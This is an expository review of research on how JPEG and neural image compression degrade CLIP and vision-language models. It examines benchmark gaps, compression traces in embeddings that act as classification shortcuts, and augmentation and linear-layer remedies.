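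### Vision-language models under extreme compression

Zhang and colleagues studied vision-language models, which combine an image encoder with a language model and give written answers to questions about images. Their benchmark covers 11 codecs, 9 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and over a million compressed images.

They used JPEG at qualities 1, 3, 5 and 6, far below 25, the lowest quality in Chen and colleagues' tests of CLIP. On libjpeg's scale, quality 1 sets every entry of both quantization tables to the cap of 255. This rounds each block's average brightness to the nearest 32 gray levels and removes every wave pattern whose coefficient is below about 128 in magnitude. Even quality 6 is coarser than the harshest JPEG setting in ImageNet-C.

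They measured both gaps for Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from Alibaba, on two benchmarks. POPE consists of yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" SEEDBench has multiple-choice questions about objects, their number and position, and any text in the picture. Besides JPEG, the table includes the neural codec ELIC and the generative codec MS-ILLM, which fills in plausible detail when it decodes an image.

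| Benchmark | Codec | Originals | Compressed | After fine-tuning | Information gap | Generalization gap | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | JPEG | 86.21 | 49.92 | 79.40 | 6.81 | 29.48 | 81% |
| POPE | ELIC | 86.21 | 76.41 | 82.31 | 3.90 | 5.90 | 60% |
| POPE | MS-ILLM | 86.21 | 61.40 | 74.02 | 12.19 | 12.62 | 51% |
| SEEDBench | JPEG | 73.81 | 60.56 | 64.31 | 9.50 | 3.75 | 28% |
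| SEEDBench | ELIC | 73.81 | 65.28 | 69.48 | 4.33 | 4.20 | 49% |
| SEEDBench | MS-ILLM | 73.81 | 56.13 | 58.55 | 15.26 | 2.42 | 14% |

With JPEG, most of the drop on POPE appears to come from a failure to generalize and most of the drop on SEEDBench from lost information, though both conclusions need qualifying.

### Is 49.92 chance level on POPE?

A score near 50 on balanced yes-or-no questions looks like guessing. But Zhang and colleagues score POPE by F1, not accuracy. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023), which introduced POPE, also uses F1 as its main measure. F1 combines precision, the share of "yes" answers that are right, with recall, the share of objects in the pictures that the model finds. If r is the recall and q is the share of absent objects to which the model wrongly answers "yes", then on a balanced test

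F1 = 2r / (1 + r + q).

| Behavior | r | q | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "yes" | 1 | 1 | 50% | 66.7 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 50 |
| Finds a third of the objects and never invents one | 0.33 | 0 | 67% | 50 |

An F1 score of 49.92 could therefore come from guessing or from a cautious model that is right two-thirds of the time. We can't tell which without the recall or the share of "yes" answers. Unclear replies could also lower the score. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026) describes several ways to read an answer from a model's output, including searching the text for "yes" or "no". If the software counts a reply such as "the image is too blurry" as "no", recall falls.

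The recovery is equally hard to interpret. A model could raise its F1 from 49.92 to 66.7 by answering "yes" every time, without recognizing anything. Reaching 79.40 does require recognition, since it implies an accuracy of at least 74%. But if the model never does worse than guessing, the 81% recovery in F1 could correspond to a recovery in accuracy of anywhere from about 35% to 97%.

Qwen-Chat-7B, an older relative of Qwen2.5-VL, provides better evidence that the objects remain recognizable. With no fine-tuning on compressed images, it scores between 75.69 and 82.32 on POPE across the four JPEG settings. It could not score that high if the compressed images no longer showed which objects were present. Qwen2.5-VL's drop to 49.92 is therefore due mostly to a weakness of that model.

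### Why the split differs by task

The contrast between POPE and SEEDBench may come partly from the choice of JPEG settings. Zhang and colleagues also report each model's average drop over the range of file sizes that the four JPEG settings produce. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, this average is 17.75 points on POPE and 19.08 on SEEDBench. The drop behind the 81% figure for POPE is twice its average, while the drop behind the 28% figure for SEEDBench is well below its average, so the two results were probably for different JPEG qualities.

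The averages allow a fairer comparison. Zhang and colleagues trained an adapter, a modified image encoder for compressed pictures, and reported its average accuracy gain over the same range. Dividing that gain by the average drop gives the share of lost accuracy that the adapter recovers.

| Benchmark | Average drop with JPEG | Average gain | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GQA (questions about everyday scenes) | 14.25 | 11.63 | 82% |
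| POPE | 17.75 | 12.62 | 71% |
| SEEDBench | 19.08 | 12.88 | 68% |
| MME (perception) | 506.9 | 285.4 | 56% |
| MMBench (mixed abilities) | 27.95 | 14.91 | 53% |
| OCRBench (reading text) | 339.1 | 52.5 | 15% |

POPE and SEEDBench hardly differ on this measure, but reading text stands out. InternVL3-1B, a model from another family, recovers 73% on POPE but only 1% on OCRBench.

This may be because the tasks rely on features of different sizes. A chair's outline and areas of color are large enough to survive heavy compression, so a model can learn to find chairs in blocky pictures. Letters differ by thin strokes, and once JPEG's rounding removes them, an "e" and a "c" may look the same after decoding.

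Generative codecs make it easier to tell the two explanations apart, because their output looks natural but may show the wrong details. StableCodec, which Zhang and colleagues tested, lowers the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL's score on SEEDBench by an average of only 3.86 points, far less than JPEG does. On OCRBench it lowers the score by 624.8 points, nearly twice as much as JPEG does, and the adapter recovers only 1.3 of those points. The codec has probably replaced the letters with other plausible shapes, and unfamiliar artifacts are an unlikely cause of the loss.

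### Larger models don't consistently lose less

If a model fails because artifacts are unfamiliar, a larger model might cope better, since larger models often generalize better. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent benefit. These are the average drops with JPEG for three families of models:

| Model | Parameters | Drop on POPE | Drop on SEEDBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 | 1 billion | 11.38 | 10.30 |
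| InternVL3 | 2 billion | 8.28 | 11.62 |
| InternVL3 | 8 billion | 7.33 | 10.06 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 3 billion | 17.75 | 19.08 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 7 billion | 18.38 | 18.00 |
| Janus-Pro | 1 billion | 8.00 | 6.77 |
| Janus-Pro | 7 billion | 22.79 | 7.16 |

When images are compressed, larger InternVL3 models lose fewer points on POPE than smaller ones, but the larger Janus-Pro loses almost three times as many as the smaller one. Zhang and colleagues note, however, that models with higher scores on the original images mostly still score higher on the compressed ones.

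This doesn't contradict the CLIP results, where ViT-L/14 lost less accuracy than the smaller ViTs. The parameter counts here include the language model, so a larger model doesn't necessarily have a larger image encoder.

### How much of this applies to CLIP

The measured split between lost information and unfamiliar artifacts depends on the fine-tuning as well as on the images. With ELIC on SEEDBench, fine-tuning recovered 49% of the drop in one experiment, while the adapter recovered 18% of the average drop. Unlike Janeiro and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues report no control with equal extra training on the original images. They also trained the adapter on photographs from COCO, the source of POPE's images, so the training may have favored POPE over the other benchmarks.

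Zero-shot CLIP labels a picture from a single embedding, whereas a vision-language model passes many image features to its language model. Chen and colleagues also used milder compression and much smaller pictures.

Comparing CLIP encoders gives a rough lower bound on the accuracy that compressed files still allow, without any training. At quality 25, ViT-B/32 labels 47.6% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly, while ViT-L/14 labels 61.3% of the same files correctly. The files therefore contain enough information for at least 61.3% accuracy, and lost information can't explain the 13.7-point gap between the two encoders. About half of that gap isn't due to compression, because ViT-L/14 already leads by 7.1 points on the original images. The cause of ViT-L/14's own 34-point loss remains open.

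Adapting CLIP to unlabeled test images provides another bound. *Semantic Anchor Transport* raised accuracy on the JPEG images of CIFAR-100-C from 27.2% to 43.9%, apparently for ViT-B/16, and from 39.1% to 55.0%, apparently for ViT-L/14. The image files did not change, so the unadapted encoders had not used all the information in them. These gains count toward the generalization gap only where they exceed the gains from the same adaptation on undamaged images.

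A failed adaptation, however, doesn't prove that the information is gone. Bao and colleagues report that Zero, another method that needs no labels, raised ViT-L/14's accuracy on ImageNet-C's JPEG images from 42.2% to 47.4% but lowered ViT-B/16's accuracy on CIFAR-100-C's JPEG images from 32.4% to 30.7%. If Zero were the only method tested, the loss on CIFAR-100-C would look irreversible.

The closest experiment to those of Janeiro and Zhang is in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026), which fine-tuned CLIP's ViT-L/14 on 20,000 ImageNet pictures with JPEG compression. It reports that the embeddings of altered images moved closer to those of the originals, while zero-shot accuracy on unaltered images hardly changed. It cites a decrease in cosine similarity as evidence, presumably a slip for cosine distance, since lower similarity would mean the embeddings had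 moved apart.

If the fine-tuned encoder gave each compressed image the same embedding as its original, CLIP would choose the same labels for both and the information gap would be zero. If the embeddings only move closer to those of the originals, that doesn't show how many labels become correct. Finding out requires measuring accuracy on the compressed images before and after fine-tuning. No published study appears to have used this comparison to separate the effect of lost information from that of unfamiliar artifacts in zero-shot CLIP while controlling for extra training.

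### Can people still recognize the pictures?

Comparing people with networks can help test whether distortion has removed the information needed to recognize an image, without retraining the networks. *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance* (2017) notes that if both do equally badly on distorted images, the images may be inherently hard to recognize. It found that people did better than networks under blur and noise.

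*Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?* (2017) argues that it is unfair to compare people with networks that were not trained on distorted images, since people may have seen such images before. This objection matters less here than in deciding whose vision is better, because a person who recognizes the truck shows that the picture still contains enough information to identify it, however the person learned to do so. If people fail to recognize it, that is weaker evidence that the information is lost, since a trained network might use cues that people miss.

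*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022) tested how well people recognize altered images, including JPEG-compressed ones. Participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and decided whether it showed a car. The experimenters estimated how much an image could change, on a scale of visual change from 0 to 1, before accuracy dropped significantly. For JPEG, the threshold was 0.94 on ImageNet photographs but only 0.60 on CIFAR-10. People, too, seem to tolerate less JPEG damage in very small pictures, so it is plausible that lost information explains some of CLIP's drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10.

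These thresholds aren't enough to determine how much, because they come without JPEG quality factors, so it is unclear whether quality 25 lies above or below 0.60 on a CIFAR-10 image. Recognizing cars is also easier than choosing among ten classes. A larger study, *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024), compared 7,718 people with models including CLIP's ViT-B/32, but its 14 kinds of image damage did not include JPEG.

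Researchers could test this directly by asking participants to sort Chen and colleagues' quality-25 images into the ten CIFAR-10 classes with no time limit. If participants got 80% right, at least 32 of the 41 percentage points of accuracy that ViT-B/32 loses at that setting could not be due to missing information.

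## Compression traces learned as shortcuts

Two papers by overlapping groups of researchers suggest that CLIP didn't learn to ignore compression, though its training on web images gave it the chance to. CLIP's embeddings contain information about an image's JPEG settings, and this information can influence which images CLIP treats as similar.

The researchers call such information metadata, although the encoders receive only pixels, not the tags stored in an image file. Anything an embedding contains about the JPEG quality or the camera must therefore come from faint marks in the picture itself, known as metadata traces.

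### Reading JPEG settings from an embedding

*Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) tested 47 image encoders without changing their weights. Of these, 24 are contrastive vision-language models, which learn from images and captions. They are the nine OpenAI encoders that Chen and colleagues tested, 11 from OpenCLIP and four from Google's SigLIP family. Another 11 learned from labeled ImageNet pictures, and the remaining 12 are self-supervised, meaning they learned from images alone.

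For the main test, Ramos and colleagues saved ImageNet pictures as JPEGs with one of six settings, which combined a quality of 75, 85 or 95 with color channels at full or the usual reduced resolution. They then trained a linear classifier to predict the setting from the embedding. A linear classifier only computes weighted sums of the embedding's entries, so it succeeds only if the encoder has already made the settings easy to separate.

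With some vision-language encoders, the classifier exceeded 80% accuracy, compared with 16.7% for random guessing. All six settings are mild, since quality 75 was the weakest compression in Chen and colleagues' tests. ImageNet's files were already JPEGs, which made the task harder.

Among the encoders trained on labels, those with a convolutional design called ConvNeXt also scored high. Self-supervised encoders generally scored lowest. The pattern was similar when the classifier had to detect sharpening or resizing. The interpolation method used in resizing was the hardest to identify, though the best encoders still scored well above chance.

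Cameras also leave traces in photographs. Ramos and colleagues collected 356,459 Flickr photographs with camera data and covered the central 95% of each one so that a classifier couldn't guess the camera from the subject. With every vision-language encoder, the classifier picked the right manufacturer from nine options more than 20% of the time, compared with 11% by chance.

The differences between encoder types are less certain for cameras than for JPEG. In the conference version of their paper, Ramos and colleagues reported that self-supervised encoders and SigLIP recovered camera information less well than most other encoders. In a later version, they cropped the pictures to the same size for all encoders, and self-supervised encoders performed best on some camera attributes.

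### When the wrong images share the compression

An encoder's embeddings could contain information about the JPEG setting without that information affecting the predicted label. To check whether it does, Ramos and colleagues used a nearest-neighbor classifier, which finds the labeled images whose embeddings are closest to the test image's and predicts its class from their labels. They used ten neighbors for ImageNet and one for iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs.

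The experiment varied which labeled images had the same compression as the query. The similarities in the table below are invented to show the mechanism. Images of the right class have a base similarity of 0.60 to the query, and images of a wrong class have 0.55. Any image with the query's JPEG setting gets another 0.08.

| Test | Right-class images | Wrong-class images | Similarity, right class | Similarity, wrong class |
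|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-same | same setting | same setting | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| All-diff | different | different | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Pos-same | same setting | different | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Neg-same | different | same setting | 0.60 | 0.63 |

A shared setting changes the order only when it favors one group. In the neg-same test, it puts the wrong class ahead.

The actual results followed this pattern. Accuracy differed greatly between pos-same and neg-same for the most sensitive encoders. JPEG had the largest effect of the four processing types, followed by sharpening and resizing, while interpolation made almost no difference. Vision-language encoders were the most sensitive and self-supervised ones the least.

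Ramos and colleagues illustrate the effect with one query and a vision-language ConvNeXt, one of the most affected models. Four of the query's ten nearest neighbors belonged to the right class when all images had the same setting, compared with eight in the pos-same test and two in the neg-same test.

However, accuracy in the all-diff test, where every labeled image had a different setting from the query, was typically only slightly below the all-same result. The same was true when each labeled image had a random setting.

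At JPEG qualities from 75 to 95, the harm to CLIP depends mostly on how compression is distributed among the images being compared, and some distributions can raise accuracy. The pos-same and neg-same tests use the same query files and, averaged over all pairs of settings, the same compression strengths, so lost image detail can't explain the difference between their results.

The neg-same test is deliberately extreme. It needs a separately compressed set of labeled images for each query, because an image in the right class for one query is in a wrong class for another. No ordinary dataset would have this arrangement for every image, though one might come close for some images.

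Camera type can have a similar effect. Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 scenes or objects twice, once with a modern smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one photograph, an encoder had to rank its match first in a collection. Some encoders did this almost perfectly when the other photographs in the collection came from the same type of camera as the match, but the success rate could fall below 85% when they came from the same type as the given photograph.

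### How a trace could change a zero-shot label

Chen and colleagues' experiments compared each image with sentences, not with labeled images that might share its compression settings. A compression trace could still affect the predicted label if it moved the image's embedding closer to some sentences than to others.

Suppose that compression adds the same vector d to every image embedding. If we ignore the small change in the embedding's length and use CLIP's maximum scaling factor of 100, the score for class k changes by

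100 × d · t_k,

where t_k is the text embedding for that class. If this change is equal for all classes, it cancels out in the softmax and no label changes. If d · t_k is 0.02 larger for "automobile" than for "truck", compression multiplies the odds of "automobile" against "truck" by e², or about 7.4, on every picture.

A trace of this kind would bias CLIP's predictions toward certain classes on compressed images. Training could produce such a bias if strongly compressed web images tended to have different captions from other images. A researcher could look for it by averaging the change in embedding over many pictures from all classes and comparing the average with the text embeddings. Ramos and colleagues didn't run this test, so their results show that CLIP's embeddings contain compression traces, but not how much of the accuracy drop reported by Chen and colleagues comes from those traces.

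### Correlations in the training data

Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) propose in *Invisible Shortcuts* that encoders keep these traces because images of different subjects tend to go through different cameras and processing. For example, if websites save product photographs at one quality and bird photographs at another, the compression becomes evidence about the subject. A network trained to predict labels or captions can then use it as a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but isn't part of what the answer means.

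To measure how closely compression and content are linked, they used Cramér's V, a statistic for two sets of categories. For n images in r classes with c JPEG settings,

V = √( χ² / (n × (min(r, c) − 1)) ).

Here, χ² measures how far the number of images in each combination of class and setting is from the number expected if class and setting were unrelated. It is the sum of (actual − expected)² / expected over all combinations. V is 0 if there is no association and 1 if the association is complete.

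For example, if 30 of 50 bird pictures and 20 of 50 truck pictures have quality 95, and the rest have quality 75, each of the four combinations of class and quality differs by 5 from its expected count of 25. This gives χ² = 4 × 5²/25 = 4 and V = √(4/100) = 0.2.

Stojnić and colleagues found an association of V = 0.047 between JPEG settings and classes in ImageNet-1k, the usual version with 1,000 classes, and 0.067 in ImageNet-21k, a larger version with about 22,000. They concede that both values are low and hard to interpret, and rely on comparing them.

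Some of this association would appear by chance. Bergsma, in *A bias-correction for Cramér’s and Tschuprow’s*, warns that V can be much too high in finite samples and proposes a correction. If class and setting were unrelated, and there were fewer settings than classes, the expected value of V² would be about the number of classes divided by the number of images. Chance alone would therefore give a V of roughly 0.028 for ImageNet-1k, which has 1.28 million images, and 0.039 for ImageNet-21k, which has about 14 million.

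If the published values are uncorrected, subtracting the part of V² expected by chance leaves about 0.038 for ImageNet-1k and 0.054 for ImageNet-21k. The association in ImageNet-21k is still about 1.4 times as strong as the one in ImageNet-1k.

Stojnić and colleagues then compared encoders trained on the two datasets, using four network designs. The encoders trained on ImageNet-21k consistently contained more information about metadata, and this information interfered more with their class predictions. This fits the shortcut explanation, but ImageNet-21k also has more images and much finer classes, and the training procedures differed slightly. A stronger test would keep these factors fixed and change only the correlation between metadata and class.

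### Tying JPEG settings to classes

Stojnić and colleagues ran such a test on ImageNet-1k. They defined 22 JPEG settings, combining 11 qualities from 75 to 95 with two color resolutions, and randomly assigned one setting to each class. They then recompressed every training image, using its class's setting with probability p and a random setting otherwise.

At p = 50%, about 52% of a class's images have the setting assigned to that class, and about 2% have each of the other 21 settings. If the classes are spread evenly over the settings, V equals p, so even p = 10% creates a stronger correlation than the original dataset has.

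They trained a ResNet50 from scratch for each of seven values of p and measured the results in three ways:

- **Metadata prediction** is the accuracy of a linear classifier that reads a metadata label, such as the JPEG setting, from the embedding.
- **Semantic prediction** is the accuracy of a nearest-neighbor classifier that predicts what the picture shows.
- **Semantic prediction distraction** is the absolute difference between accuracy in the pos-same and neg-same tests. If these accuracies are 80% and 70%, the distraction is 10 points. For cameras, it is the difference in retrieval success between the two collections described earlier.

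At p = 0, the linear classifier predicted the JPEG setting with near-chance accuracy, which was lower than its accuracy for a network trained on the original ImageNet. As p rose, metadata prediction became more accurate and distraction increased. Accuracy on the original test images hardly changed under weak correlations but fell clearly under strong ones.

The researchers also made test sets in which compression matched the class as it had in training. Accuracy on these sets rose with p. This is the most direct evidence of a shortcut, because the networks must have used the compression to help choose the class.

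Networks trained with a strong link between JPEG compression and class also revealed more about how much an image had been resized, which company made the camera and what aperture the photographer used. Stojnić and colleagues conclude that the networks learned to rely on faint pixel-level signals in general.

Repeating the experiment with two ViTs gave similar results. Networks also became more sensitive when the amount of resizing, rather than the JPEG setting, was linked to the class. In another variant, some classes had a fixed JPEG setting for all their images, while the other classes had random settings. This had a stronger effect than linking the setting to the class for only some of the images in every class.

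In every ResNet50 examined, a linear classifier could already predict the metadata well after the second of five blocks of layers, and better still after the third. In deeper blocks, its accuracy kept rising for the network trained with a strong JPEG correlation but fell for the one trained on the original ImageNet. The latter network therefore discards much of the compression information before producing its embedding.

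### CLIP's training method and camera metadata

CLIP learns from captions, so Stojnić and colleagues also looked for correlations between captions and camera settings in Re-LAION-2B, a revised version of LAION-2B. About 40 million of its images still have camera tags. They used software to group the captions into 6,238 topics and compared camera settings across topics. Photographs of football, for instance, tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land.

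They then built three training sets of 6.4 million images each. To strengthen the correlation in the first set, they kept only images from the 40 most common topics for each combination of camera manufacturer, aperture, exposure and light sensitivity. To weaken it in the second, they cut the topics within each combination to the same number of images. The third set was a random sample. They trained a ResNet50 on each set with CLIP's contrastive loss.

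| Training set | Cramér's V | Distraction by metadata | Accuracy on object classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker correlation | 0.166 | usually lower than with the random sample | highest |
| Random sample | 0.255 | intermediate | intermediate |
| Stronger correlation | 0.396 | consistently highest | lowest |

The distraction results support the shortcut explanation, and a small ViT and a ConvNeXt gave consistent results. The linear classifier's ability to predict metadata was less conclusive. The differences in accuracy are also harder to interpret, because limiting each camera combination to 40 topics changes the mix of subjects as well as the correlation. Stojnić and colleagues report that common topics remained common in all three sets, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

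The training was also much smaller in scale than CLIP's, with 320 image-caption pairs per batch instead of 32,768. Picking the right caption from 320 is easier, so the benefit of using a faint cue may differ at full scale.

Neither experiment trained a model on captions while varying how closely JPEG settings were tied to image content. The experiment that varied JPEG correlations used networks trained on ImageNet labels, and the experiment with CLIP's loss varied camera metadata. The spillover from JPEG to camera traces in the ImageNet networks makes a similar JPEG effect plausible in caption-trained models, but doesn't demonstrate it. The correlation between JPEG settings and captions in OpenAI's training data is also unknown.

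Captions could also teach an encoder about cameras directly. Radford and colleagues note that some image descriptions in YFCC100M, a collection of 100 million photos, consist of camera exposure settings. Such captions would reward an encoder for detecting exposure, even if exposure were unrelated to the photo's subject. No published work shows how common they were in CLIP's own training data.

### Weak augmentation as another explanation

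Ramos and colleagues had earlier suggested a different cause, CLIP's limited use of augmentation, the practice of randomly altering training images. CLIP's training used only random crops, which leave most compression traces in place. Self-supervised models often train with strong blur and color changes, which damage faint traces.

To test this idea, Ramos and colleagues trained a ViT-B/32 on 15 million captioned images, with and without random blur, color changes and grayscale conversion. With these augmentations, the embeddings contained much less information about image processing, and processing interfered much less with class predictions. This evidence for the augmentation account is closer to CLIP than the JPEG experiment on ImageNet, in that the model learned from captions.

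But weak augmentation can't be the whole explanation. Ramos and colleagues note that SigLIP was also trained without heavy augmentation, yet its embeddings contain less information about JPEG settings than those of other vision-language models. Google trained SigLIP on a different collection of web images, so weaker correlations in that data might explain the exception, but nobody has measured them. Stojnić and colleagues' standard ResNet50 training included a range of augmentations, yet a linear classifier could still predict the JPEG setting 37% of the time.

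The two explanations are compatible. An encoder would be most sensitive to compression traces if they helped predict the labels or captions in its training data and augmentation did little to hide them. Both may have been true of CLIP's training. Self-supervised models train without labels or captions but are still somewhat sensitive to compression. Stojnić and colleagues suggest that these models can use the traces to recognize that two altered views come from the same photograph.

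Raising p in the ImageNet experiment strengthens the correlation between class and JPEG setting, but it also reduces the variety of compression within each class. At p = 0, every class contains images with all 22 settings, which teaches the network to ignore compression, much as JPEG augmentation would. At p = 100%, each class has only one setting. The higher accuracy on matched test sets shows that the networks used the correlation, but some of their increased sensitivity to compression may come from the reduced variety.

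Giving all images the same JPEG setting would help separate these effects, because it removes both the correlation and the variety. Stojnić and colleagues came close to this when they trained a network on synthetic pictures of ImageNet classes, generated with Stable Diffusion and all saved with the same high-quality JPEG setting. A linear classifier could then identify the six JPEG settings with 29.9% accuracy, compared with the 16.7% expected by chance.

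They suggest that the generator reproduced compression traces from its training images, along with the traces' correlations with image content. Their result also fits a simpler possibility, that compression never varied in the network's training data, so the network never learned to ignore it.

An experiment on captioned images could settle whether CLIP learns compression traces as shortcuts. It would train models with CLIP's loss, varying the strength of augmentation and the correlation between JPEG settings and caption topics, to measure how much each factor contributes.

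### Sensitive encoders and generated images

Sensitivity to faint traces can also be useful. Researchers have found that CLIP's embeddings help distinguish AI-generated images from photographs, and Stojnić and colleagues suspected that metadata traces were part of the reason. They tested this with the ResNet50s from the JPEG experiment, labeling each image as real or generated by its nearest neighbor.

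The network trained on the original ImageNet averaged 57.3% over 19 test sets, not far above the 50% expected from guessing on balanced sets. Stojnić and colleagues report that networks trained with p at 50% or 100% did "noticeably better". This supports a link between metadata sensitivity and detection, at least in these networks, but it doesn't show how much of CLIP's detection ability comes from that sensitivity.

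A detector could achieve a similar result by distinguishing file formats, without being able to recognize generated content. *Fake or JPEG?* (2024) found that GenImage, a dataset for training detectors, contains JPEG photographs but uncompressed generated images. Compressing the generated images made detectors trained on GenImage much more likely to classify them as real.

Compression might have caused that result by destroying the marks left by the image generator, so the researchers also compressed real photographs of faces, which have no such marks. As compression increased, the detectors recognized more of these photographs as real, and their accuracy was already 94.8% at quality 95. The detectors had partly learned to treat JPEG compression as a sign that an image was a real photograph.

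*AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) avoids this problem by saving all real and generated images as JPEGs with identical quantization tables. The same control would strengthen Stojnić and colleagues' comparison. If their more sensitive networks kept their advantage after identical compression, differences in file format couldn't explain it.

CLIP-based detectors also appear to use more than faint traces. *Raising the Bar of AI-generated Image Detection with CLIP* (2023) reports that its detector still works well after resizing and compression, which weaken the traces that conventional detectors rely on, and suggests that it uses higher-level image features. This is compatible with Stojnić and colleagues' claim that metadata sensitivity explains only part of CLIP's ability, since a detector could use both, relying on the higher-level features when the traces are weak.

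## Training and adaptation that reduce the loss

Changes to an encoder's initial training, later updates to its weights, or extra processing of each test image can make it less sensitive to JPEG compression. These methods can reduce accuracy losses from unfamiliar artifacts or learned compression traces, but not losses from detail that compression has removed.

### Stronger augmentation

In the augmentation experiment described earlier, Ramos and colleagues trained a ViT-B/32 from scratch with the color changes, grayscale conversion and blur used to train DINOv2, a self-supervised encoder. They also fine-tuned an OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 pretrained on LAION-2B, with and without these augmentations.

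In both cases, the augmentations made the encoder much less sensitive to processing. Camera traces also weakened, though less consistently. The fine-tuning result matters most in practice because it suggests that the owner of a finished model needn't retrain it from scratch. However, fine-tuning still takes a lot of computation. By default, a run makes 32 passes over 15 million captioned images. Counting repeats, that is 480 million image-caption pairs, more than OpenAI's whole collection contains.

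None of these augmentations involves JPEG, but they disturb the same parts of the picture. Converting an image to grayscale removes every color error. A Gaussian blur of width σ pixels multiplies the strength of a wave pattern with f waves per pixel by

exp(−2π²σ²f²).

A Gaussian blur with σ = 1 pixel keeps 6% of the strength of a pattern with three waves across eight pixels, and 73% of one with a single wave. A network trained on many blurred images therefore can't depend on the fine patterns that JPEG rounds most coarsely.

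The same formula suggests that blur would help less with very small images. Enlarging a CIFAR-10 image from 32 to 224 pixels stretches the three waves over 56 pixels, so a blur with σ = 1 leaves 94% of their strength and one with σ = 2 leaves 80%. Ramos and colleagues tested mild JPEG settings on larger images, so their results don't show how much of CLIP's lost accuracy on CIFAR-10 this training would recover.

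Stojnić and colleagues studied augmentation in more detail with ResNet50s trained on ImageNet labels. Their standard training already included RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen alterations to each image. Removing any one of these alterations usually made the network more sensitive to metadata. Adding blur made it less sensitive to processing but had little effect on its sensitivity to camera traces. Only the combination of color changes, blur and grayscale consistently and greatly reduced both kinds of sensitivity.

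The combination also raised accuracy on three test sets that differ from the training images:

| Test set | Standard training | With color changes, blur and grayscale |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C (15 kinds of damage) | 44.2% | 45.0% |
| ImageNet-R (objects in various artistic styles) | 34.5% | 37.7% |
| ImageNet-Sketch (sketches) | 26.4% | 30.0% |

The gain is smallest on ImageNet-C, the only set that contains JPEG damage. ImageNet-C also contains blurred images, on which training with blur obviously helps. If JPEG images accounted for the whole rise in the average, accuracy on them would have risen by 12 points, but it may not have changed at all. The larger gains on artworks and sketches probably have little to do with compression, since training on grayscale images can make a network rely less on color.

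Compressing the training images is a more direct augmentation. In the ImageNet experiment with random JPEG settings, this removed nearly all information about the setting from the embeddings. For CLIP, the setting would have to be chosen independently of the caption, or the augmentation could create a new shortcut.

The size at which images are compressed probably matters too. Compressing a 224×224 training crop produces blocks 8 pixels wide, whereas the blocks in a compressed CIFAR-10 picture are 56 pixels wide once the picture is enlarged for the encoder. To prepare an encoder for thumbnails, the augmentation would have to shrink some images, compress them and then enlarge them. This adds little to training time, because JPEG compression is fast compared with running the network.

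### A linear layer that hides the JPEG setting

Not everyone who uses CLIP can retrain it, so Stojnić and colleagues also developed a method that leaves the encoder unchanged and passes its embeddings through an added linear layer, f. They train f against a linear classifier, h, which is trained to identify the JPEG setting. The labels come from compressing ImageNet images with known settings.

Training alternates between two steps. In one, f stays fixed while h learns to predict the setting from the transformed embeddings. In the other, h stays fixed while f learns to make that prediction fail. The loss for f has three terms:

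- **Preservation:** −α log σ(f(x)·x / τ), averaged over images x, keeps each transformed embedding similar to the original one.
- **Separation:** −β log(1 − σ(f(x)·f(y) / τ)), summed over pairs of different images x and y with the same JPEG setting and divided by the number of all pairs, pushes such images apart.
- **Confusion:** γ KL(uniform ‖ h(f(x))), averaged over images, is zero when h gives every setting the same probability, and grows as its predictions become more definite.

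Here σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The values are α = 40, β = 20, γ = 1 and τ = 0.1. With τ = 0.1, lowering the dot product of two same-setting images from 0.2 to 0 reduces their unweighted separation penalty from 2.13 to 0.69.

The layer starts as the identity, so it initially leaves the embeddings unchanged. Each step lasts ten epochs, and the pair of steps repeats ten times. For CLIP's ViT-L/14, whose embeddings have 768 entries, the layer has about 590,000 weights, compared with 304 million parameters in the encoder. Because the encoder doesn't change, its embeddings of the training images can be computed once and reused.

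Stojnić and colleagues applied the layer to several encoders, including CLIP and SigLIP. It consistently reduced both the information about metadata and the interference with class predictions. Although they trained the layer only on JPEG settings, it also reduced sensitivity to other image processing and to the camera used. Accuracy often rose on ImageNet-C and the two sets of artworks and sketches, especially for vision-language encoders and supervised ConvNeXts, but it sometimes fell for less sensitive encoders such as DINOv2.

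They also compared the layer with augmentation on a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. Random guessing would identify the JPEG setting 16.7% of the time.

| Remedy | JPEG setting identified | Distraction by JPEG | Distraction by camera type | Class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3% | 2.7 points | 3.5 points | 78.2% |
| Augmentation | 30.7% | 1.4 points | 1.6 points | 77.3% |
| Linear layer | 31.2% | 0.8 points | 2.3 points | 77.2% |
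| Both | 24.7% | 0.3 points | 1.6 points | 76.5% |

Together, the two remedies remove nearly all of the distraction by JPEG, but they lower accuracy on ordinary test images by 1.7 points. For this network, that loss is worth accepting only if the labeled images are compressed very unevenly, because the uncorrected distraction is only 2.7 points even between the most and least favorable arrangements.

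These accuracies come from a nearest-neighbor classifier, which passes both the test image and the labeled images through the layer. In zero-shot classification, the layer would transform only the image and not the text embeddings, so the two might no longer match, depending on what the layer does.

In the simplest case, compression adds a multiple of the same unit vector d to every embedding, and the layer deletes the component along d:

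f(x) = x − (x·d) d.

The dot product f(x)·t with a text embedding t is then the same as if the layer had deleted that component from both embeddings. This removes the bias toward certain classes described earlier, along with whatever d contributed to recognizing objects. A trained layer may not do exactly this. Stojnić and colleagues don't report how the trained layer affects text matching, which would be easy to measure for CLIP and SigLIP.

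The layer also can't repair damage that differs from picture to picture. If rounding erased a wheel's spokes and the embedding no longer reflects them, no fixed linear map can recover them.

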